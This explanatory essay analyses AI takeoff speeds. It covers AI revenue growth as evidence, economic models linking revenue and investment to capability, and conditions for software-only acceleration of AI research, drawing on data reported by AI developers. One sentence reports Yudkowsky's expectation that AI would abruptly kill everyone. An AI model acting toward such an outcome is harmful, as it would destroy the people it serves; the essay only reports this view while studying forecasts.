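In early 2023, a supporter of the slow-takeoff view proposed using AI revenue to score the two sides. Suppose people who expect a fast takeoff think general AI systems could be earning anywhere from $10 million to $10 trillion a year when it begins, with equal probability for each of the six tenfold steps in that range. People who expect a slow takeoff think revenue will pass through all six steps first. If revenue reaches $1 billion before takeoff begins, it has passed two of the six steps. The fast-takeoff side gave that only a two-thirds chance, so the evidence favours the slow-takeoff side by a factor of 1.5.

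OpenAI and Anthropic together now earn about $108 billion a year, so we have passed about four of the six steps. The factor is now 3, which means that someone who started with equal confidence in both views would have lowered their probability of a fast takeoff from 50 to 25 per cent.

A critic objected that expecting a fast takeoff doesn't imply any particular revenue for today's AI. Current models could become as useful as the internet and then stall, while powerful AI comes from something different. The critic also thought that $1 billion of revenue had always been predictable, since the translation market alone was worth about $60 billion. The factor of 3 does depend on an even spread of probability that few people who expect a fast takeoff would accept. Still, the growth in revenue is strong evidence against one version of their view, in which AI remains commercially minor until a small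 project suddenly transforms the world.

### Christiano's higher probability

Despite that evidence, Christiano became less confident in a slow takeoff, by his own test. Around the time of the exchange with Yudkowsky, he put the chance of a fast takeoff at about 30 per cent. A comment published with *A "slow takeoff" might still look fast* raises the estimate to between 40 and 50 per cent. The comment appears to be Christiano's, since its writer calls the 30 per cent estimate his own. At the time of the comment, the writer thought general AI was earning billions of dollars a year.

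He has become more doubtful that AI will skip the intermediate stages, and puts the probability below 10 per cent. Almost all of the probability he now gives to a fast takeoff is on cases that would only just fail his test. *Davidson On Takeoff Speeds* compares this sort of progress to the face of Mount Everest, which is continuous but far too steep to ski down.

Takeoff can fail the test even when AI's part of the economy grows steadily, as in the essay's example of a part that quadruples every year. The comment puts the boundary at roughly threefold growth a year. Suppose AI can replace people completely, so that total output is human output plus AI output, and AI output triples every year. Total output first doubles within a year when AI output goes from matching human output to three times as much, which raises the total from 2 to 4 times human output. Over the previous four years, AI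 output rose from about 1 per cent of human output to 100 per cent, which almost doubled the total by itself. Ordinary growth in human output pushes the total past a full doubling, so takeoff is slow. If AI output grows much faster than threefold a year, total output grows too little beforehand and takeoff is fast.

Recent sales growth is on the fast side of that boundary. OpenAI and Anthropic took in $17.7 billion in 2025, so their revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was running at about six times the 2025 rate. Revenue isn't the same as output, and such growth may not last until AI is doing as much as people. But heavy investment is one reason AI's contribution is growing so fast, so the spending that prevents an overhang can also make takeoff fast by Christiano's test.

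The comment gives several reasons to expect slower growth later. Work that still needs people may limit output, and computers and other equipment will take time to build. Investment may also be growing more slowly by then, since budgets already in the hundreds of billions are harder to multiply. However, developers may use a large share of their AI systems for AI research, which would speed up progress while AI was still a small part of the economy.

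According to the comment, the biggest question is probably how large AI revenue gets before transformative AI arrives. If it reaches tens of trillions of dollars a year, a slow takeoff is very likely. If it reaches only tens or hundreds of billions, takeoff speed depends heavily on how much investors think AI companies are worth. Present revenue is in this lower range, but investors have valued OpenAI and Anthropic at about $2.2 trillion combined.

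Some people who expect a fast takeoff argue that AI capability is growing much faster than the economic value AI produces. One was willing to bet at two-to-one odds that Christiano's prediction would fail. Effective compute for the largest training runs has probably grown more than tenfold a year while American output has grown at its usual rate, which supports their argument. AI revenue supports it less, because it has also multiplied every year. Ordinary economic growth so far doesn't settle the older dispute, because Yudkowsky expected output to stay on trend until AI abruptly killed everyone.

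The argument becomes much stronger if powerful AI is only a few years away. World output grew by about 3 per cent a year in 2025 and 2026. To complete a four-year doubling by the end of 2028, it would have to grow by about 37 per cent in both 2027 and 2028. Anyone who expects AI to double the economy within a single year by 2029 is therefore almost certainly predicting a fast takeoff, however steadily companies have invested. More investment wouldn't necessarily change that, because it could speed up both the one-year doubling and the growth before it.

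## Models in which AI revenue pays for better AI

If takeoff speed depends partly on how fast AI revenue grows, forecasters need a way to predict that growth. Several groups have built models that connect spending, capability and economic value. The models differ most in where the money for the next round of investment comes from, which in the simplest version is the previous year's sales.

### A minimal loop

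The following loop is an illustration, not a forecast. It has three assumptions:

1. Each year, developers invest a fixed share of the previous year's revenue in compute.
2. The effective compute a dollar buys grows 4.2-fold a year, as it did in the earlier example of a frozen budget.
3. Revenue is proportional to effective compute raised to the power θ (theta).

θ is roughly the percentage by which revenue rises when effective compute rises by 1 per cent. If θ is 0.5, four times as much effective compute brings in twice as much revenue.

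Growth is easiest to follow in logarithms, which turn multiplication into addition. Let g be the yearly log growth of effective compute per dollar, which is ln 4.2, or about 1.44. Investment grows as fast as revenue did the year before, so

log growth of revenue = θ × (last year's log growth of revenue + g)

When θ is below one, growth settles at a steady rate, the same from one year to the next. Solving for that rate gives

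log growth of revenue = θg ÷ (1 − θ)

| θ | Yearly growth in revenue | Yearly growth in effective compute |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.9x | 7.8x |
| 0.5 | 4.2x | 18x |
| 0.6 | 8.6x | 36x |
| 1 | no limit | no limit |

A small increase in θ, from 0.5 to 0.6, doubles the growth factor. If θ is 1, growth keeps accelerating, with each year's growth factor 4.2 times the last. Revenue that doubled this year would grow 8.4-fold next year and 35-fold the year after.

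The formula doesn't include the share of revenue that developers invest. If θ were 0.5 and developers permanently doubled that share, revenue would eventually be twice as high as it would otherwise have been, but it would grow at the same rate as before. Raising the share speeds up growth for a while, and the speedup fades once the share stops rising.

If developers sold effective compute as a plain commodity, so that progress only made the same thing cheaper, θ would equal 1 − 1/ε, where ε is the price elasticity of demand. The steady growth rate would then be (ε − 1) × g, the same formula that applies to spending after a price cut. With the elasticity of 1.42 from Zhang and Zhang's simulation, θ is about 0.3. With an elasticity of 0.7, revenue shrinks by about a third every year. θ stays below 1 however elastic demand is, so for the loop to run away, better AI would have to do things that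 customers couldn't buy before at any price.

### Why the boom does not reveal θ

Estimates of θ based on actual revenue vary with the period used. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) combined the revenue run rates of OpenAI and Anthropic and found that the total grew 3.1-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025. In the first part of 2026 it grew at an annual pace of 7.5-fold, reaching $105 billion in August. Putting these growth rates into the formula gives θ values of 0.44, 0.52 and 0.58. But the two companies' latest run rates add up to about $130 billion, so growth since August has been around twofold a year, which implies a θ below 0.4.

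A constant can't change that much in a few months. The formula assumes that revenue grows only because AI gets better, and that investment grows only as fast as revenue. Neither was true during the boom, because customers were still discovering what existing models could do and investors were supplying capital from outside.

Suppose revenue grows fourfold in a year.

- If both assumptions held, θ would be 0.49.
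- If outside capital also doubled investment relative to revenue, investment grew eightfold and effective compute about 34-fold. It took much more compute to produce the same revenue growth, so θ is only 0.39.
- If, in addition, revenue would have doubled even without better models, as new customers adopted what was already on sale, better AI accounts for only the other doubling. θ is then 0.20.

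If adoption then levelled off and investment stopped rising relative to revenue, growth would drop from fourfold a year to 1.4-fold. Errors in the other direction are also possible, because a developer that runs out of computing power can't serve everyone who wants its model, so its revenue understates what the model could earn.

You and Bye also suggest that revenue may grow in spurts. OpenAI earned about $28 million in 2022, and its run rate passed $1 billion in 2023 after ChatGPT and GPT-4. Growth then slowed to threefold in 2024. They suggest that coding agents crossed a similar threshold of usefulness around the release of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 in late 2025. If each threshold sets off a wave of adoption, θ is high just after a threshold is crossed and low between thresholds, and its long-run average depends on how many thresholds remain.

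### Davidson's model: spending as an assumption

Davidson avoided the problem by not modelling revenue. His 2023 report for Open Philanthropy estimates how much additional effective compute developers will need during takeoff, and then how quickly they will get it.

Davidson's best guess is that training AI able to perform all cognitive tasks takes 10,000 times as much effective compute as training AI able to perform 20 per cent of them, though he considers anything from 10 times to 100 million times plausible. He draws partly on GPT-3, which took about 300 times as much training compute as GPT-2. He guesses that two more improvements of that size might take AI from 20 per cent of tasks to all of them, which would make the gap nearly 100,000-fold. He also draws on brain size. People with 10 per cent larger brains score about five IQ points higher on average, and extending that relationship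 very far suggests a gap of only about a hundredfold. But this comparison treats intelligence as a single scale, whereas AI may be far better at some tasks than others, and so perform 20 per cent of tasks long before it can perform all of them.

Spending starts to grow faster at the model's wake-up point. Davidson sets this where AI could readily automate about 6 per cent of cognitive tasks, although a footnote in the same report says 3 per cent. After that, he assumes:

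- World spending on AI computation doubles about every three years. He based this on the growth of chip sales, the time it takes to build a chip factory, and how fast countries expanded munitions production in wartime.
- The share of the world's AI chips used for the largest training run roughly triples each year until it reaches a limit. (The growth rate he gives beside this figure corresponds to a doubling.)
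- Spending on chip research doubles about every four years, and the labour devoted to better algorithms grows by about 25 per cent a year.
- The largest training run never costs more than about 1 per cent of world output.

In a simple version of the model, effective compute grows about fivefold a year until the share of chips reaches its limit, and about 2.5-fold a year after that. Davidson then added complications one at a time.

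| Version of the model | Years from 20% to 100% |
|---|---|
| Rising human investment only, simple version | 8 |
| Rising human investment only, with more bottlenecks | 12 |
| AI also automates research and other work | 5 |
| Median when the inputs are uncertain | 3 |

In Davidson's model, automation shortens takeoff from 12 years to 5 because AI does a growing part of the research on chips and algorithms. Automation also raises world output, and part of the increase goes to training. If growth in world output rises from 3 to 7 per cent a year, spending on the largest training run grows 4 percentage points faster. This is the only way AI's economic success pays for better AI in the model, and it is indirect because the money comes from the whole economy, not from AI companies' sales.

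The last row comes from 10,000 simulations with different inputs. Davidson discarded combinations of inputs in which AI could already automate a noticeable part of the economy, which reduced the typical gap to about 2,000-fold. He also allowed for AI research being easier to automate than other work. In 80 per cent of the simulations that reached full automation by 2100, takeoff took between 0.8 and 12.5 years.

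Investment has the largest effect when the gap is small. If the gap were only a hundredfold, developers could get a tenfold increase by using more of the world's existing chips in one training run, and the simple version's takeoff would shrink from eight years to two or three. Most of the simulated takeoffs of under a year are cases of investment overhang, where the gap is small and developers have plenty of room to move existing chips into one training run.

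Still, Davidson does not list investment growth among the seven inputs most important for takeoff speed. The first two on his list are the compute needed for AI that can do everything and the size of the gap. His three-year median therefore rests mainly on quantities he had very little evidence for. He also admits that his spending assumptions are "hacky", because he didn't model anyone's reasons for investing.

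The investment boom seems to have started earlier than he expected. By his estimate, automating even 1 per cent of cognitive tasks would add about $500 billion a year to world output. You and Bye cite an estimate that the generative AI industry had annualised revenue of around $175 billion in June 2026. Judged by revenue, then, the boom began well before AI could automate 3 per cent of cognitive tasks, let alone 6, though AI may be able to automate more than customers yet use it for.

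Spending has also grown faster than Davidson assumed. Capital expenditure at the four largest American technology companies will nearly triple between 2024 and 2026 if they carry out their plans, whereas he expected a doubling to take three years. His assumptions imply that spending on the largest training run grows between 2.6-fold and 3.8-fold a year after wake-up, and Epoch AI's estimate of 3.5-fold is within that range. His largest error was on algorithms, where he deliberately chose a cautious figure and assumed that efficiency would double about every two years. Most estimates of the gain are now threefold a year or more.

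Investment matters more to his result at the faster rates. If effective compute grows 15-fold a year, as in the earlier illustration, developers cross a 10,000-fold gap in 3.4 years without help from AI. If spending is frozen, effective compute grows only 4.2-fold a year and the crossing takes 6.4 years.

### GATE: an investor who sees the whole future

In Davidson's model, investors react to what AI can already do. In *GATE* (2025), Epoch AI's model of AI and the world economy, a single planner looks ahead and decides how much to invest.

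At every moment, the planner divides world output between consumption, AI chips and data centres, research on chips, research on algorithms, and ordinary capital such as factories. The planner also divides computing power between training and inference. More training lets AI do more kinds of task, while more inference supplies more "digital workers" for the tasks it can already do. Tasks that only people can do hold back output because tasks depend on one another. The planner maximises households' total benefit from consumption over all future years, with later benefits counting for less.

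Growing quickly is expensive in the model. The cost of adding an amount x to a stock K of ordinary capital is

cost = x + a × x² ÷ (2K)

where a says how costly it is to hurry. If a is one year and the stock is worth $100, adding $10 of capital costs $10.50, but adding $100 costs $150. A similar rule makes it costly to add chips too quickly, so the planner spreads purchases over several years instead of buying everything at once.

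Even so, the planner's best plan in *AI and explosive growth redux* (Potlogea and Ho, 2025) puts $25 trillion into AI in 2025 alone, or 24 per cent of world output. The sum is so large because full automation would be so valuable. Workers around the world earn about $50 trillion a year. If full automation were worth that much, bringing it forward by a single year would justify spending close to $50 trillion. The four largest technology companies' actual combined capital expenditure in 2025 was about a sixtieth of the planner's figure.

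One obvious explanation for the difference is that a company keeps only part of the value its research creates, since competitors copy its ideas. Potlogea and Ho tested this by adjusting the model so that the planner took into account only a tenth of the effect of research spending, and investment in 2025 hardly changed. But the adjustment applies only to research. The planner still gets the full benefit of every chip, whereas Collis and Brynjolfsson's estimate suggests that a real developer's customers keep much of the value. The GATE results don't rule out this explanation, because the model has no market in which a developer could fail to collect the value it creates.

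Uncertainty makes a bigger difference. When Potlogea and Ho also made the planner think there was a 50 per cent chance that automation would stop at 30 per cent of tasks, AI investment fell to about 15 per cent of world output. The planner can't tell whether automation will stop there until AI can do more than 30 per cent of tasks, when it learns that full automation is achievable and revises the plan. Real investors will probably never get such a clear answer. Full automation is also always possible in GATE, even when the planner doubts it, so the model can't show what happens if investors' doubts turn out to be right.

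Potlogea and Ho suggest other reasons why people invest less than the planner would. Investors may expect regulation or special taxes on AI profits, or think robots for physical work will be too expensive. They may avoid unfamiliar risks, copy one another, or know something important that the model leaves out. Potlogea and Ho can't identify the main cause, but they treat the result as some evidence that the world is investing too little in AI, to be weighed against the harm AI could do.

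The result of the *GATE* model depends on a planner who makes the investments, receives all the gains from automation and knows, or at least strongly suspects, that they are coming. No company is in that position. The economist Ben Golub, in a review published by Epoch AI, notes that the planner's solution is not meant to represent what a market would do. The *GATE* paper suggests that the solution may be a reasonable forecast if the main markets are competitive. So far it has been a poor one. With its standard settings, the model predicts that world output will grow by 23 per cent in 2027, which Potlogea and Ho themselves call extremely unlikely. Output grew by only about 3 per cent in both 2025 and 2026.

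GATE is more useful as an estimate of how large an investment overhang could be. The four companies' planned spending for 2026 is about 0.7 per cent of world output. Even the uncertain planner would spend more than 20 times that share. If investors became as confident as the planner, their desired spending could rise very quickly, though building enough chip factories and power stations to match it would take years.

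### Erdil and Besiroglu: reinvesting the economy's output

In *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) ask whether reinvestment would produce explosive growth once AI can replace most human labour. They define explosive growth as world output rising more than 30 per cent above its previous peak in a single year.

At present, investors can pay for more machines but can't quickly add more people to work with them, so each extra machine adds less than the one before. If investors can also pay for AI workers, labour and machines can grow together, and the returns no longer diminish. Nordhaus's model gives a similar result when capital substitutes easily for labour. But his growth accelerates because capital keeps improving, whereas Erdil and Besiroglu first assume no technological progress at all. In their simplest model, output grows by more than 30 per cent a year if

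cost of an AI worker ≤ $150,000 × s^(10/7)

where s is the share of output that people save and invest. The cost is what it takes to build an AI system that does the work of one person. Erdil and Besiroglu estimated it at about $15,000, from 2023 chip prices and a rough figure for how much computation a human brain performs. At that price, people have to save 20 per cent of output, which Western countries have often done. If chips and machines wear out at 30 per cent a year, the required rate rises to about 40 per cent, which some East Asian economies have reached.

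The estimate for the brain is very uncertain. If the true figure is ten times higher, an AI worker costs $150,000, and the condition holds only if people save everything they produce. Later improvements in chips and algorithms would help, but these numbers don't show that explosive growth was affordable at 2023 prices.

They also imply far more AI investment than exists today. In this model, growth is fastest when 70 per cent of all investment goes to AI workers. With a savings rate of 20 per cent, that is 14 per cent of output, close to the 15 per cent that GATE's uncertain planner chooses.

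One objection is that investment takes time to have an effect. Erdil and Besiroglu therefore repeated the calculation, assuming that the investment taking effect each year is a weighted average of past spending, with recent years weighted most. They report that explosive growth still occurs.

For example, suppose an economy would grow at 57 per cent a year if investment took effect immediately, but the average delay is three years. The investment taking effect today is smaller than today's spending because it was made when spending was lower. At 30 per cent growth, it is a little over half of today's spending, which is just enough to sustain that growth. The delay therefore nearly halves growth but doesn't stop it. However, an economy that would grow at 35 per cent without the delay would grow at about 21 per cent with it and miss the threshold.

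Growth can also accelerate if part of the investment goes into research. This happens when

λ/φ + β > 1

Here β is the percentage by which output rises when all physical inputs rise by 1 per cent, and λ/φ is the percentage by which technology eventually improves when research spending rises by 1 per cent. If their sum is above one, doubling investment eventually more than doubles output, which pays for more than twice as much investment. This condition corresponds to a θ above one in the minimal loop. Using estimates from Bloom and colleagues of how quickly ideas get harder to find, Erdil and Besiroglu calculate that the sum is above one if β is above about 0.68. Economists usually assume β is close to one.

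Their third argument does not require a lasting change in the growth rate. If AI automated 90 per cent of tasks and had unlimited capacity to do them, output would rise about 32-fold, even on a pessimistic assumption about how much the remaining tasks hold it back. That is growth of 41 per cent a year if spread over 10 years, or 12 per cent if spread over 30. The slower rate would be extraordinary but not explosive by their definition. Capacity is limited, however. They estimated that all the world's computing hardware in 2023 could run at most about 100 million simulated workers, far fewer than the number of people with jobs.

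All three arguments depend on AI being able to replace human labour on most or all tasks. Demand plays almost no part in them, because people either consume or invest whatever the economy produces. Erdil and Besiroglu estimate about a 50% chance of widespread automation followed by explosive growth by 2100. Ordinary growth in 2025 and 2026 is little evidence against their argument, since AI doesn't yet replace labour that broadly. For the same reason, their model is little help in predicting the next few years, when developers will still depend on sales or on investors who expect future sales.

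### Revenue as a gauge of capability

You and Bye point to another use of revenue, in a model from Kokotajlo's AI Futures Project. In August 2026 the group started using revenue to help predict when there will be an "automated coder", an AI so capable that the leading developer would rather dismiss its human programmers than stop using AI for coding.

The forecasters first relate the leading AI company's revenue to capability, measured on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. In the past, revenue has risen about tenfold for every 15 points on the index. They then guess how much revenue a company would have when it first built an automated coder, and use the past relationship to convert that revenue into a score on the index. Finally, they use their wider model of compute and research to predict when AI will reach that score.

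Epoch AI estimates that the best score on the index has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024. At the historical ratio, revenue would grow about 8.6-fold a year. Anthropic's run rate had grown about tenfold a year for several years, but the forecasters thought this growth would soon slow, and used a lower median of five- to sevenfold a year for the current rate. Anthropic's run rate then rose from a reported $65 billion at the end of July to an estimated $80 billion at the end of October, a pace of about 2.3-fold a year. One quarter is too short to settle much, but growth has slowed sooner and more sharply than the forecasters assumed.

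Their relation has the same mathematical form as the third assumption of the minimal loop. They treat each point on the index as a fixed percentage increase in effective compute, so revenue is again proportional to effective compute raised to a power. If effective compute grows 15-fold a year while revenue grows 8.6-fold, the power is about 0.8. Using this value for θ in the minimal loop would make revenue grow more than 200-fold a year. The historical ratio evidently reflects much more than capability, including wider adoption and, in Anthropic's case, customers won from OpenAI.

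The forecasters acknowledge part of this. The ratio doesn't separately account for changes in profit margins or in how much computing power a company uses to serve customers, so they adjust for these by judgement when they choose their numbers. They also give more weight to how much AI speeds up programmers in their own field. Kokotajlo was struck that revenue, this speed-up and the length of coding tasks AI can complete all pointed to similar dates. Since he chose the inputs for all three, their agreement is weaker evidence than three independent measurements would be.

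The method's crucial assumption is that revenue and capability will keep their past relationship. If a price war halved developers' revenue while their models kept improving, the method would wrongly indicate slower progress. Falling revenue could also cause a real slowdown, because developers would have less to spend on the next model. The method models only how capability affects revenue, not this reverse effect, so it can help to date a milestone but can't show whether customers will pay for the work needed to reach it.

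## Whether AI research can speed up without more outside money

In models that link revenue to better AI, somebody has to pay for each round of progress. That could change if AI systems did the research themselves. A developer that already had enough chips could use them to run more and better automated researchers, and progress could speed up even if the developer's sales didn't grow.

Software-only acceleration means that AI speeds up AI research through better algorithms while the stock of chips stays roughly fixed. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) explain that this could be fast because a developer can put an improved model to work on research almost immediately, whereas better chips usually take years of manufacturing and construction. They estimate that once AI matches expert researchers at today's running costs,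 one leading developer's chips could do the work of at least millions of top researchers, compared with the thousands such companies now employ. Some of the paper's 22 authors work at OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft.

### The condition for acceleration

Better software lets the same chips run more automated researchers. But improvements get harder to find, as they did in the chip industry. Which effect is stronger depends on r, the number of times software efficiency doubles when the total research done so far doubles.

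Suppose AI does all the research, and each doubling of total research doubles the software's efficiency r times. If r is 2, the software becomes four times as efficient, so the same chips can run four times as many AI researchers. Doubling total research again takes twice as much work, but the larger workforce finishes it in half the time. If r is 0.5, the workforce grows only 1.4-fold, so the next doubling takes 1.4 times as long. Progress therefore accelerates if r is above one and slows if it is below one.

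Economists estimate r by dividing the past growth rate of efficiency by the growth rate of research effort. Tadepalli estimates that efficiency at fixed tasks has grown about 2.5-fold a year and research staff about 2.4-fold. In logarithms, that gives an r of 0.92 ÷ 0.86, or 1.07. The table compares this figure with others Tadepalli collected. Its last column illustrates a case where AI does all the research, efficiency starts out growing threefold a year, and doubling the number of researchers doubles the pace.

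| Evidence | r | Range | Years until progress is ten times as fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 | never |
| Tadepalli's estimate | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 | 12.5 |
| Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 | 4.0 |
| Language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 | 1.7 |

Small differences in r greatly change how quickly progress speeds up. If r is 1.07, efficiency would have to double about 50 times before progress was ten times as fast, and researchers would probably reach some limit long before that. Chan and colleagues, using estimates of r from 1.2 to 1.9, calculate that progress could become ten times as fast within about 1.5 years.

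These estimates may be too high for a developer with a fixed stock of chips, because some of the past efficiency gains probably came from researchers having more computing power for experiments every year. The world's stock of AI chips has grown about 3.3-fold a year. If computing power made up half of research effort and grew at that rate, Tadepalli's r would fall from 1.07 to about 0.9.

Tadepalli adds a second condition, that AI must take over research tasks quickly enough. Otherwise, the number of automated researchers grows rapidly, but tasks that only people can do slow them down. Taking over more tasks isn't enough by itself either, because the same chips then have to handle more tasks.

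Tadepalli estimates how fast AI is taking over tasks by using measurements of how long a task AI can complete, which come from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems. The second condition is met, with a value of 3.45 against a threshold of one. Both conditions hold in 49 per cent of simulations that allow for uncertainty in the inputs, though Tadepalli warns against treating that figure as a probability. A lasting acceleration occurs in none of the simulations in the slowest fifth for efficiency growth, compared with 85 per cent of those in the fastest fifth.

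### Experiments need chips

Tadepalli's model leaves out the computing that researchers need for experiments. An automated researcher still has to test its ideas, and if a fixed stock of chips limits the number of tests, adding researchers eventually achieves little.

*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) estimates σ, the elasticity of substitution between research staff and computing, which measures how easily one can replace the other. If σ is above one, more researchers can make up for scarce computing, for example by choosing experiments more carefully. Software-only acceleration is then possible if r is also above one.

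If σ, the elasticity of substitution between computing and research labor, is below one, computing limits research no matter how many researchers there are. Acceleration would then require ideas to get easier to find as software improves, so much easier that a fixed human staff could have produced explosive progress without AI. Whitfill and Wu consider that fairly implausible.

Their data consist of 27 yearly observations from four developers: DeepMind from 2014, OpenAI from 2016, Anthropic from 2022 and DeepSeek from 2023, all up to 2024. They estimated each developer's staff, wages, computing prices and research computing, then examined how the ratio of computing to staff changed as computing became cheaper relative to wages.

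They did this in two ways and got opposite answers. When they measured computing in raw calculations, σ was 2.58, which means staff and computing can easily substitute for each other. When they counted how many experiments a developer could run at the scale of its largest models, σ was −0.10. A negative value is impossible in their model, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero. At zero, extra researchers add nothing unless they can also run more experiments.

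The answers differ because calculations got cheaper while full-scale experiments got more expensive. If the price of a calculation falls to a tenth but the largest model needs 1,000 times as many calculations, a full-scale experiment costs 100 times as much. As these prices changed, developers spent a growing share of their research budgets on computing. If they were buying raw calculations, they were switching to something cheaper, as buyers do with a good substitute. But if they were buying full-scale experiments, they were spending more despite rising prices, presumably because they couldn't do without them.

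The data are too weak to settle which description is right. Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for research computing, so they assumed that it was always a third of training computing, based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024. That assumption fixes the number of full-scale experiments in advance, which undermines the second estimate in particular. Epoch AI later estimated that about 90 per cent of OpenAI's research and development computing in 2024 went to experiments and 10 per cent to final training runs. The two sources may define training differently, but nine to one is very different from the one to three that Whitfill and Wu assumed.

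Much depends on how well small experiments predict the results of large ones. If researchers can extrapolate from training runs a thousandth of the full size, they can run a thousand times as many tests on the same chips. If AI also gets better at extrapolating, that number could keep rising. Chan and colleagues call the evidence on computing mixed. They note that researchers can already extrapolate some results from very small runs, but that such runs may reveal little about what works at ever larger scales. Adding researchers also does little to shorten large training runs, which can take three months or longer.

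### Adding up the loops

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, by Tom Cunningham and eight co-authors, explains how software improvements and sales can reinforce each other. In the software loop, better algorithms make AI more capable, and more capable AI finds better algorithms. In the economic loops, more capable AI earns more revenue, which pays for data and for chips to train models, run experiments and operate automated researchers.

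The strength of a loop is roughly the percentage gain that a 1 per cent gain produces after one pass through the loop. Progress accelerates by itself if the strengths of all the loops add up to more than one.

Cunningham and his co-authors put numbers only on the software loop. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, and the calculation runs as follows:

1. Algorithmic efficiency and research effort have each grown about threefold a year, so r is 1.
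2. Doubling efficiency should raise a model's score by about 4.5 points, because doubling training compute does.
3. For progress to sustain itself, those 4.5 points must at least double research effort. That is about 15 per cent more research per point, compounded continuously.

They then compare this threshold with Anthropic's experience. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when there was no conclusive evidence that AI made engineers faster. Anthropic's engineers have since reported that Claude makes them about four times as productive. Spread over 16 points, that is about 9 per cent a point. At that rate, an extra 4.5 points would raise research effort only about 1.5-fold, giving the software loop a strength of about 0.6, which is too weak to sustain an acceleration on its own.

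Different assumptions easily change this result. The fourfold gain is the engineers' own estimate and probably too high. In a METR survey, technical workers reported gains of 1.4-fold to twofold, and a twofold gain would mean only 4 per cent per point. But the gain per point may have risen recently. If the whole fourfold gain came over the last eight points, the recent gain would be 17 per cent per point, above the threshold.

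The assumed rate of algorithmic progress matters just as much. With Epoch AI's best guess of tenfold a year, r would be about 2.1 and the threshold would fall to 7 per cent, below the 9 per cent at Anthropic. But research effort may now be growing much faster than threefold, which would lower r. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing used for internal coding by AI had grown 100-fold in six months. In a short note on the paper, METR (2026), where two of its authors work, calls the calibration "very loose" and says a substantial acceleration can't be ruled out.

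Revenue from sales could make up the shortfall in the software feedback loop. If software contributes about 0.6, the economic loops need to add about 0.4 to bring the total to one. The strength of the loop through training compute is θ, which measures how strongly revenue responds to effective compute. Rough estimates of θ range from 0.2 to 0.6, so the total could already be above or below one. This sum combines several weak estimates, but it suggests that revenue could matter a great deal when software feedback alone falls just short. Progress has already sped up once. Epoch AI found that the best score on its index rose by about 8 points a year until around April 2024 and by about 15 points a year since. The newer pace has been roughly steady, whereas in a self-sustaining acceleration it would keep increasing.

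In *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues extend the loops to the whole economy, including the industry that designs chips. In their simplest model, growth becomes explosive once AI has automated 13 per cent of the tasks in every sector. Automating a task in chip research contributes about ten times as much as automating one in ordinary production. The low threshold depends on assuming that the remaining human tasks never become a bottleneck, which the authors consider unrealistic. Even above the threshold, growth could take decades to become dramatic. The model also lets the economy buy more chips, so it does not show that software could produce explosive growth with a fixed number of them.

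### Why an acceleration might fade

A software loop might be strong enough for a while and then weaken. Suppose training a model has two steps that each use half the computing, and AI can improve only one of them. Making that step ten times as efficient cuts the total computing by 45 per cent, and further improvements to it can never bring the cut above 50 per cent. Some improvements also have a ceiling. For example, code that already uses half of a chip's capacity can at most double in speed.

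*An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares an AI agent to a robot that helps pick apples. The robot quickly picks the apples it can reach and leaves the higher ones to people. Progress jumps when a new robot arrives, then slows until a taller one replaces it.

METR tested agents on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. According to The Decoder, contestants had made training 33 times as fast in 82 steps. METR estimated that each further 1 per cent improvement took a person about 16 hours and cost roughly $2,500. It then gave six AI models up to $10,000 of computing each to improve on a well-optimised version, and they made only small contributions. The agents started after people had found most of the easy improvements, so the test is better evidence of how much AI can help with difficult improvements than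 of how much it can help overall.

### What the laboratories report

Most of the direct evidence comes from AI developers. *When AI Builds AI*, a report from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, warns that outsiders depend almost entirely on "patchy, voluntary releases of information from companies".

Anthropic has published the most detailed measure, its R&D Automation Index. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that Claude "led" 26 per cent of Anthropic's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1 per cent in February. "Leads" is the second-highest level on a scale devised by Epoch AI, and means that Claude can complete most of a task from a brief instruction while a person supervises. Claude at least collaborated on more than 90 per cent of the work, but Anthropic found no area in which Claude worked without people.

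To build the index, Anthropic divided its research into 378 task categories and weighted them by staff time. It used its own models to rate them based on internal records such as Slack messages. Because it published only the totals, outsiders can't check how it rated particular tasks.

The share of work that AI leads also doesn't measure how much faster research goes. If the 26 per cent took no time and everything else took as long as before, research would go about 1.35 times as fast. Speeding up one step can also make another step the bottleneck. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that Claude writes so much of Anthropic's code that people's capacity to review it has become the constraint.

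Anthropic's engineers merged about eight times as many lines of code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. But more code doesn't necessarily mean proportionally better models. In its September 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5.5, Anthropic reported no sustained doubling in the pace of progress attributable to AI. The technology writer Ramez Naam also interprets OpenAI's results on real research tasks as flat.

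Neither finding rules out a later acceleration. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), which examines an earlier Anthropic risk report, criticises the company for overlooking that research could speed up substantially before AI fully automates it. It also warns that staff surveys are hard to calibrate. Developers could help answer the question by publishing how they divide their research budgets between staff, experiments and automated researchers, and how quickly their algorithms improve.

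### Customers compete with researchers for chips

Automated research costs money even when a developer already has the chips, because those chips could be answering customers' requests instead. Willison (2026) describes an OpenAI chart in which the company's median researcher went from spending almost nothing on coding agents in February 2026 to about $600 a day in late August, which would be $150,000 over 250 working days.

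In 2024, OpenAI used most of its computing for research. Epoch AI estimates that it spent about $5 billion on computing for research and training, and roughly $2 billion on computing to serve customers. OpenAI's sales have grown greatly since then, so serving customers may now take a larger share.

How a developer divides its computing between customers and research depends partly on how fast it expects software to improve. Suppose every dollar of computing used to serve customers brings in $2. Moving $1 billion of computing to research then costs the developer $2 billion of revenue, which could have bought twice as much computing a year later. A developer that expects steady progress would usually do better to keep its customers, but one that expects today's research to speed up all later progress might reasonably turn some of them away.

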